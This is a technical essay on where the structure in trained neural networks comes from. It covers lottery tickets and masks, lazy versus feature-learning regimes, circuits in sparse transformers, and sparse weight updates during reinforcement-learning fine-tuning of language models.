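The ticket from initialization nearly matched the dense network and did better than the random mask by about three standard errors. Of the sites that became the ticket's own codes, 69.3% began as near-codes, compared with 54.6% for the random mask. The ticket's near-codes were therefore in more useful places, although it didn't start with more of them overall.

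The row for the dense network is the best evidence about ordinary training, because it involves no mask. Of the sites that became codes, 59.4% started as near-codes, compared with 38.9% of all sites. Codes therefore tended to form where the random weights were already close. Yet about 41% of the codes formed at sites with at least two entries wrong, so starting as a near-code wasn't necessary.

The last column follows the sites where the dense network ended up with codes. Before masking, 59.4% of them were near-codes. A random mask reduced this to 45.6%, while the ticket's mask raised it to 66.6%. That gain of about 7 points came from the mask alone, since the surviving weights kept their starting values, but it is only about twice its standard error. Ten epochs of dense training raised the share by another 10 points. The later ticket's weights had therefore already learned from the data,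 so its 78.9% doesn't measure what was present at initialization.

### How removing a weight creates a code

It may seem odd that a mask can bring a site closer to a code without changing any surviving weight. It can because C₁ combines all of a neuron's weights, and each weight affects several entries at once. Suppose that a neuron has weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and that the mixing table multiplies them by these patterns:

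(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1)

The four results add up to (1.0, −0.2, 0.6, −0.2), which has two wrong signs because this neuron's four entries should all be positive. Removing the weight of 0.5 changes the sum to (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3), an exact code. The surviving weights had their values from the start, but the code appeared only when the mask removed the interfering weight.

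Bebchuk and Shavit show the same effect in one full run with a magnitude mask that kept a quarter of the weights. The trained dense network had an accuracy of 0.978. Applying the mask to the starting weights produced many new codes and, without any training of those weights, an accuracy of 0.856. Training the masked network raised this to 0.963. They suggest that this effect is why the supermasks of Zhou and colleagues work. Their figures for near-codes in a ticket therefore describe the starting network after masking, so part of the organisation they measure comes from the trained network that supplied the mask.

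The starting weights still matter. When Bebchuk and Shavit kept the mask of a trained dense network but drew new starting weights, the mask lost part of its advantage. Frankle and Carbin had found the same with image networks, but in Bebchuk and Shavit's experiment the reason is visible. The mask helps because removing particular weights cancels interference among the others, and new weights interfere in different ways.

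### Crowded neurons

A neuron takes part in several clauses, so codes in the same neuron can interfere with one another. Bebchuk and Shavit found that some sites close to a code did not become one during dense training, mostly in neurons where many other sites were also close to codes. Other sites that had not looked promising early on quickly became exact codes.

In the run with the magnitude mask, one neuron began with a code for the clause of inputs 2, 5, 7 and 12. Keeping that code would have left the neuron with four codes, but after sparse training it had three, and the code for that clause was in another neuron. Sparse training often recovered a code in a different neuron. In the main experiment, the ticket from initialization had about 53% of the dense network's codes in their original places, compared with 20% for the random mask.

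For this reason, Bebchuk and Shavit define a ticket as a set of sites that can together develop into compatible codes. A mask is one way to make those sites available, and different masks can make the same set available. *The Feature-Space Alignment Hypothesis for Neural Network Sparsity* (2026) gives a related explanation of why pruning eventually fails. In its experiments, accuracy collapsed when the pruned network's features diverged from those of the dense network. Choosing sparse weights to preserve those dense features, independently of the original weights, recovered the lost performance after the same amount of retraining. Preserving the original weights may therefore matter less than preserving what they compute together.

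Bebchuk and Shavit also built masks from C₁ early in dense training, before the finished weights were available. Their rules ranked sites by how close they were to a code, how quickly they were approaching one, or both. In networks with 16 and 32 hidden neurons, these masks usually recovered more exact codes than masks from SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow or early weight sizes, but they were only slightly more accurate than masks from early weight sizes. The rules require knowing which inputs belong to each clause. This gives them an advantage that would not be available in most tasks, and it means the masks contain information about the correct answer.

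Bebchuk and Shavit limit their claims to toy networks and compare the result to curing cancer in mice. Codes still formed in networks with up to 256 hidden neurons, but they don't expect other architectures to use the same patterns of signs. In the widest networks, nearly every method of choosing a mask gave close to perfect accuracy, so the choice of sites matters less when there are many neurons.

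### Circuits pruned out of trained language models

Pruning has a different purpose in research on language models, where a mask usually isolates the part of a trained model that performs one task. Researchers don't apply this mask to the starting weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) isolated such parts in small transformers they had trained on Python code.

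They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. One task was to close a string with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they learned a mask over the model's nodes, which are single neurons and the channels through which layers read and write information. They fixed the removed nodes at their average activity and searched for the fewest nodes that could keep the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

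The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction.

Learning a mask can create a working subnetwork, so Gao and colleagues also tested whether the full models rely on these circuits. Removing only the circuit's nodes from a full model severely harmed its performance on the task. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole context, so they predicted that a long list would weaken the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary dense models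 of similar ability. These results are good evidence that the mask isolated something the trained model uses.

Gao and colleagues forced most of the models to be sparse during training. After every update, they set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. Each model started dense, and they kept fewer and fewer weights over the first half of training, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in a thousand. They also limited how many nodes could be active at once. For comparison, they searched for circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well, and found that its circuits were about 16 times larger.

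The same search found much smaller circuits in the sparse model than in the dense one, so the compactness came mainly from how the model was trained. A dense model can easily spread one concept over many neurons, but the neurons in a sparse model have too few connections for that. Finding a tidy circuit by pruning a sparse model therefore doesn't show that an ordinary model contains an equally tidy one. Sparse training also took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense training to reach the same ability, and the circuits for harder tasks still included neurons with several functions.

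Sparse training also makes it hard to distinguish selecting a circuit from building one. A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. Connections survive because they have grown, and they can keep growing afterward. The final list of nonzero weights doesn't show which connections had an advantage at initialization and which gained one later.

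### Controls on untrained networks

Edge-popup can make an untrained image network classify photographs, so researchers who search a trained model for circuits should run the same search on an untrained copy as a control, with the same examples and limit on circuit size. If they found equally small and accurate circuits in both, the circuits would reflect the search more than anything the model had learned.

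Masks over nodes are probably less prone to this problem than masks over single weights, since Malach and colleagues proved that removing whole neurons from a network with one hidden layer creates no new features. The proof doesn't cover transformers, where removing a channel in one layer changes the input to later layers, so the control is still necessary.

Sparse autoencoders need the same control. An untrained transformer gives each token its own random vector and passes it from layer to layer. A sparse autoencoder trained on this activity could easily learn a feature that responds only to the word piece "man". That feature would be easy to interpret from the texts that activate it, but it would reflect the text rather than anything the transformer had learned. Finding interpretable features in a trained model is therefore weak evidence of learned structure unless an untrained copy gives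 fewer or simpler ones.

These controls can show that training added something, but not whether a particular starting pattern caused a particular final one. Testing that requires changing the starting pattern and then training the whole network without a mask. The Boolean networks are well suited to this because C₁ makes the patterns easy to read and edit. An experimenter could choose two neurons that both raise the output and are about equally crowded, only one of which has a near-code for a certain clause. Exchanging only their four numbers for that clause, while keeping all the other numbers and the order of the examples the same, would test whether the final code follows the near-code to the other neuron. Exchanging the neurons completely wouldn't test this, because the network would still compute the same function.

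A second run could replace the near-code with a pattern far from any code. If the code for that clause then formed in another neuron and accuracy stayed the same, the near-code would have determined only where the code formed. If the network never learned the clause, or learned it much later, it would have needed the near-code to learn the clause in the usual way.

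## How training conditions change the answer

How much a near-code or any other precursor matters depends on how far training moves the weights. If the weights hardly move, the finished network can only recombine the features it started with. If they move far, training can build new features. The same network can do either, depending on the size of its starting weights and a few other settings.

### The lazy and feature-learning regimes

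Write f(x; θ) for a network's output on input x with weights θ. Close to the starting weights θ₀, the output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ) · gᵢ(x)

Here gᵢ(x) is the rate at which the output for x changes as weight i increases, measured at θ₀. The formula is a weighted sum of the functions gᵢ, which act as features and depend only on the starting weights. Training determines the coefficients, which are the distances the weights move.

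In the lazy regime, this approximation holds throughout training. In the rich (or feature-learning) regime, the weights move far enough to change the gᵢ. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) associates the rich regime with S-shaped learning curves and a preference for simple solutions, such as sparse ones.

A network with two weights, u and v, shows the difference. Let its output be uv minus the starting value of uv, so that it begins at zero, and let the target be 1. If u and v both start at c, they stay equal, and training ends when u² = 1 + c².

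| | Both weights start at 10 | Both weights start at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Final value of each weight | 10.05 | 1.005 |
| Change in each weight | 0.5% | about tenfold |
| True output at the weights that solve the linear formula | 1.0025 | 26 |
| Output's sensitivity to the weights, u² + v² | 200, rising to 202 | 0.02, rising to 2.02 |
| Time to get halfway to the target | 0.0035 | 2.3 |

When the weights start at 10, the linear formula gives nearly the right weights. When they start at 0.1, it raises each weight by 5, which makes the output 26 times the target. The sensitivity also determines how fast the network learns. It barely changes when the weights start at 10, so the output approaches the target smoothly. With starting weights of 0.1, it grows a hundredfold, so the output rises slowly at first and then climbs suddenly, as it did in the earlier network a·b·x.

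### Present at the start, but not sparse

In the lazy regime, the features come from initialization, as in the first account. But training doesn't need to select a small set of weights, because it can reach the target by changing all of them slightly.

To see this, give the network two inputs, each with its own pair of weights:

output = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂, minus its starting value

The network trains on a single example with inputs 2 and 1 and target 2. If the two products change by w₁ and w₂, any solution must satisfy 2w₁ + w₂ = 2. When all four weights start at 10, training changes the products by 0.80 and 0.40, so both pairs contribute. When all four start at 0.01, the changes are 0.995 and 0.010. Undoing the second pair's change would reduce the output by 20% in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

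Both pairs began with identical weights, so the sparse result did not need a lucky subnetwork. The first pair grew more because its input was larger, and growth in proportion to size then widened the gap. Starting values can still shift the result. If the second pair starts at 0.1 and the first at 0.01, the changes are about 0.61 and 0.77.

Whether structure is present at the start of training is a separate question from whether it forms a sparse subnetwork. In a lazy network, the structure can be there from the start without being sparse. A feature-learning network can end up sparse even though the part that came to dominate had no advantage in its starting weights.

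The lazy regime also makes magnitude pruning uninformative. If every weight moves by half a percent, the weights that are smallest after training are mostly the ones that were smallest before it, so the mask reflects little of what training did. Frankle and Carbin's LeNet was evidently different, since a mask based on the trained weights worked better than one based on the initial weights.

Some tasks need features that a lazy network cannot build. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) studies networks that judge whether two symbols are the same. A useful neuron has weights for the second symbol that are either equal or exactly opposite to its weights for the first. If they are opposite, the neuron's input is zero whenever the symbols are the same. Rich networks form this pattern and reach the best possible accuracy once they have trained on enough symbols.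 Lazy networks show no clear pattern of this kind and rely on statistical associations, which need far more training data and work less well as the symbols' dimension changes.

### Wentworth's tangent-space tickets

John Wentworth doubted that gradient descent could find a hidden subnetwork and proposed another version of the lottery idea. His tickets are functions in the parameter tangent space, the set of all functions the linear formula can produce from a given θ₀. As *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* summarizes it, initialization determines this space, training rules out the functions that do not match the data, and gradient descent in effect picks one of the rest at random.

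This avoids the problem with the hidden dog detector. In the lazy regime, gradient descent moves weight i in proportion to the average of (y − f(x)) · gᵢ(x), so it adjusts the weight on any feature that correlates with the remaining error, without having to disconnect anything first.

However, the proposal shares a weakness with supermasks. If a network has more weights than training examples, its tangent space will usually contain a function that fits any set of labels, including wrong ones, so we learn little from finding the trained function there. The stronger claim, which an experiment can test, is that the features fixed before training are good enough to handle new examples.

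Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, suggested testing this by initializing a network at random, finding the lowest-loss function in its tangent space, and checking whether that function does about as well as the real network trained by ordinary gradient descent. With squared error, finding the function amounts to solving one large system of linear equations. The system has many solutions, so the experimenter must add a penalty to choose among them. Both methods can usually fit the training examples, so the important comparison is their accuracy on new ones.

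The evidence is mostly against the tangent-space version as an account of typical networks. One commenter on the essay pointed to research in which the linear approximation did substantially worse than training, even for ordinary fully connected networks, and another doubted that the proposal applies to recent language models. The same-different task shows one reason for such a gap. Wentworth's version still reasonably describes lazy networks, and the question is which settings make networks lazy.

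### The size and balance of the starting weights

Large starting weights favour the lazy regime, as in the two-weight example, but the balance between layers also matters (*Get rich quick*, 2024). In two-layer linear networks, learning tends to be rich when the starting weights are balanced and lazy when they are not. With a nonlinear activation, unbalanced weights can lead to either regime.

The two-weight network suggests why, since each weight moves at a speed proportional to the size of the other. If u starts at 10 and v at 0, then v rises to 0.1 while u moves by only 0.005%. When u is a neuron's incoming weight and v its outgoing one, the neuron keeps responding to the same inputs, and training only changes how the network uses it. With the sizes reversed, almost only the incoming weights move. If a neuron has many inputs, its small incoming weight vector can then change direction quickly,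 which is rapid feature learning.

The size of the starting weights also affects how easily selection can be seen. Pinson's race between neurons was clearest when those weights were very small, so the best evidence that training selects well-placed neurons comes from networks deep in the feature-learning regime.

### Width

Very wide networks are often lazy, because many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose a network has n pairs of weights that all start at 1. It adds the pairs' products, divides by √n and subtracts the initial result, so its output starts at 0. To reach an output of 1, a network with one pair must raise each weight by 41%, while a network with 10,000 pairs needs to raise each by only about 0.5%.

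This result depends on the division by √n. If the network divides by n instead, each weight must rise by 41% at any width. So width alone does not make a network lazy. *From Lazy to Rich* also notes that differences in scale between layers can cause lazy learning even when the starting weights are small.

Widening a network adds possible tickets, but it may also move the network towards a regime in which training can succeed without selecting any of them. This complicates Frankle and Carbin's reasoning that larger networks train more easily because they contain more possible tickets. Researchers can attribute an improvement from widening to the extra tickets only if they hold the regime fixed.

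### Learning rate

*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) lists the learning rate, the size of the initial weights and the weights that read out the answer among the factors that affect the regime. If the steps are very small, the overall learning rate only changes how long training takes. Different rates for different layers have a larger effect because they determine which layer changes most. Large steps can also make training depart from the smooth path that the equations describe.

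A low early learning rate also made it possible to find winning tickets at initialization in VGG-16 and ResNet-20. The ticket experiments link this success only to stability, and a stable network can still learn new features, so they don't show that a low rate works by making these networks lazy. For example, the two-weight network that starts at 0.1 reaches the same solution on every run, even though its weights grow tenfold.

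The two regimes are also broad categories. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* argues that networks with different designs, objectives and training procedures can learn features in different ways and still count as rich. Finding that a network is not lazy therefore does not show how much of its structure came from favourable starting values.

### Weight decay and the move from lazy to rich

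A network can also change regime during training. Kumar and others describe grokking as a move from an early lazy regime to a later rich one. On this view, the network first fits its training examples with features close to those it started with. These features suit the task badly, so the network fails on new examples. Later its features change, and it generalizes. He and colleagues relate their work on modular addition to this research. A related theory by Tian divides grokking into three stages: lazy learning, features developing independently, and features interacting.

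Weight decay can help cause the move because it keeps shrinking the weights after the training error is almost zero. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 1, a weight that gets no other updates shrinks tenfold in about 2,300 steps. So a network that began with large weights can drift slowly towards the conditions for feature learning.

The modular addition experiments only partly fit this picture. Without weight decay, Ding and colleagues' network kept every frequency and failed to generalize, as one might expect if the starting features were never replaced. But in He and colleagues' network, frequency selection began during memorization, so the first stage was not purely lazy.

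### Dense training before rewinding

The larger image networks yielded matching subnetworks only after a few hundred steps of ordinary training. In *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet*, Paul, Larsen and colleagues (2022) investigated what those steps contribute. They trained ResNets of three sizes on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, and changed which images each network saw before the rewinding point. They then searched for a mask using the full training set, as usual.

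With all the images available, 400 training steps were enough to give a good starting point on CIFAR-10 and 800 on the other two datasets, but half as many were not. The researchers then ranked the images by difficulty, using the gap between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct label early in training. When a network saw only easy images, half as many steps gave an equally good starting point, while hard images made the results worse.

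The variety of the training images mattered less than whether their labels were correct. For a fixed number of steps, a random sample worked at least as well as the whole training set, and on CIFAR-100 a sample of 4.1% was enough. But when 10% or 50% of the images had random labels, training on the easiest images for half the usual number of steps worked better than every other choice, including training on all the data for the full number of steps.

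A small number of easy, correctly labelled examples was enough to produce the networks' gains in this period. This favours gradual formation for these networks, since the useful starting point depended on what they had learned. It does not show which features they learned, or whether the surviving weights had an advantage before training began.

The experiment also suggests that dense training works differently from learning-rate warmup, which can make tickets trainable from initialization. Using easy images shortened the dense training but did not reproduce warmup's stabilizing effect. A small share of medium-hard to hard images was enough to reproduce that effect.

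### A ticket test with known answers

It is hard to say what a ticket in an image network should learn. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (Thériault, 2026) uses a model where the weights to be learned are known. A "teacher" network with fixed weights generates data, and a "student" network is trained to recover those weights. Both are restricted Boltzmann machines, which learn how likely different inputs are instead of labeling them. Each hidden unit stores one pattern of weights across all the input units.

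Thériault's theory predicts that when the student has more hidden units than the teacher, some of its units learn the teacher's patterns, one unit per pattern, and the others settle on unrelated patterns. In this solution, the number of spare units does not affect how well the student learns the teacher's patterns. The student usually reached this solution when the data were not too noisy, but reducing the learning rate too quickly sometimes left the student stuck near a worse one, in which two units shared one pattern.

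The ticket test had four steps:

1. Train a student with eight hidden units on data from a teacher with four.
2. Find the four units whose patterns grew largest.
3. Return those four to their starting values and train them alone.
4. Train four units with new random values for comparison.

The rewound units learned faster at first, but their lead shrank to zero and both small networks reached the same solution. Thériault attributes this to the training algorithm, which adds noise and, given enough time, explores the possible solutions regardless of where it started.

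This comparison is cleaner than most ticket experiments because every hidden unit connects to every input. The two small networks therefore have identical wiring, and only their starting values can explain the difference in speed. The patterns that came to match the teacher's fastest resembled them only slightly at the start, which led Thériault to suggest that their position in the loss landscape may matter more. However, the model is small and the method removes whole units, so the result may not carry over to methods that mask individual weights.

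### Fine-tuning starts from trained weights

Fine-tuning continues the training of a model that has already learned from a large body of data, so a subnetwork present at the start of fine-tuning may have formed during pretraining. This limits what the early search for tickets in the language model BERT can show, because researchers began from its pretrained weights.

More recent work has studied reinforcement learning, which rewards a language model for good answers. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after this training and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate supplied answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

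"Subnetwork" has a different meaning in this research and refers to the weights that change. The rest keep their pretrained values and still contribute to the output, so nothing is pruned.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. This restricted model scored 72.2% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% for the fully trained one, and the two ended with nearly identical weights. Two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. The source of the training text seemed to have the most effect on how many weights changed. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers also left most weights unchanged, but a preference-training method changed nearly all of them when its data were unlike the model's usual output.

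### Small changes that rounding hides

Later studies questioned whether the other weights had really stayed fixed. Many language models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with few significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), this format rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 therefore needs an update of roughly 0.00008 before its stored value changes. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a typical step is more than twenty times too small.

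In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran the same training with 32-bit numbers. The models performed identically, and the sparsity disappeared. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared 32-bit weights with their 16-bit copies within the same training runs of a 30-billion-weight model. At each step, more than 99% of the 32-bit weights changed, but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the 16-bit copies did.

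This undermines the claim that reinforcement learning trains a small subnetwork and leaves the other weights unchanged. It also makes the retraining result less surprising, since freezing weights that would have changed only slightly should make little difference.

The pattern of visible changes still needs explaining. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test for unchanged weights and found that 36% to 92% stayed the same after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. A higher learning rate made most of the sparsity disappear, as expected if rounding hides small changes. But common training software accumulates changes at higher precision, so repeated small steps in the same direction would eventually become visible. Zhu and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning does tend to change certain weights, and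 that rounding exaggerates this tendency.

They found this preference in five models trained from the same pretrained model with different data and algorithms. In one layer, the overlap between the sets of changed weights was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance (1 would mean identical sets). Hu and colleagues saw something similar within a single training run. Each step changed 0.6% of the weights, so ten steps could cover at most 6%, yet by the tenth step about three quarters of the positions that changed had also changed before.

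Rounding may also account for part of this agreement, because even a small change to a small weight can be visible after rounding, and every run from the same model starts with the same small weights. In the experiment that provides their strongest evidence, Zhu and colleagues rotated the pretrained weights without changing the model's function, and the extra overlap between runs disappeared. The location of the visible changes therefore depends on how the pretrained weights are arranged, as well as on what the model computes.

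Full training may consistently favour particular weights, but a model can learn the same task through others. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* reports experiments that trained only a random 1% of the weights in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. Nearly all of the 20 random selections tested on each model matched or outperformed full reinforcement learning, although any two had only about 0.5% of their combined weights in common. The restricted runs used a learning rate a hundred times higher than full training and collapsed more often, and performance fell sharply when only about one weight in ten thousand was trained.

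The number of changed weights is also a poor measure of how much a model has changed. In a small image-classification test, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the shift in a model's output probabilities on a new task predicted how much of an old task it forgot far better than the distance its weights had moved. None of these results shows whether reinforcement learning builds new circuits or adjusts the use of existing ones.

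### The four questions in each regime

The table sets the main training conditions against the four questions about origin. "No direct evidence" marks questions that the experiments leave untested.

| Training condition | Does a suitable subnetwork exist at the start? | Does training pick it out? | Does training create something new? | What determines the kind of structure and its place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
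| Lazy regime | Features exist, spread over the whole network. Sparse tickets: no direct evidence | Selection is unnecessary. Whether any occurs: no direct evidence | New combinations of nearly fixed features | Starting weights determine the features, and data determine how the network combines them |
| Feature learning in small networks | Yes, subnetworks that can learn the task | Partly: well-placed neurons and frequencies tend to win | Yes, neurons turn and waves align | The task determines the kind; starting weights strongly influence the place |
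| Feature learning in larger image networks, usual learning rates | Researchers found them only after some dense training | No direct evidence | Yes, early training makes subnetworks trainable | Kind: data and design. Place: example order matters as well as initialization |
| Pretraining of language models | No direct evidence | No direct evidence | Yes, circuits such as induction heads form | Kind: data and design. Place: no direct evidence |
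| Reinforcement learning on a pretrained model | Yes, many sets of weights are enough, but pretraining has already shaped them | Visible changes favour certain weights, and rounding exaggerates this | New circuits: no direct evidence | Pretrained weights influence where changes land. Kind: no direct evidence |
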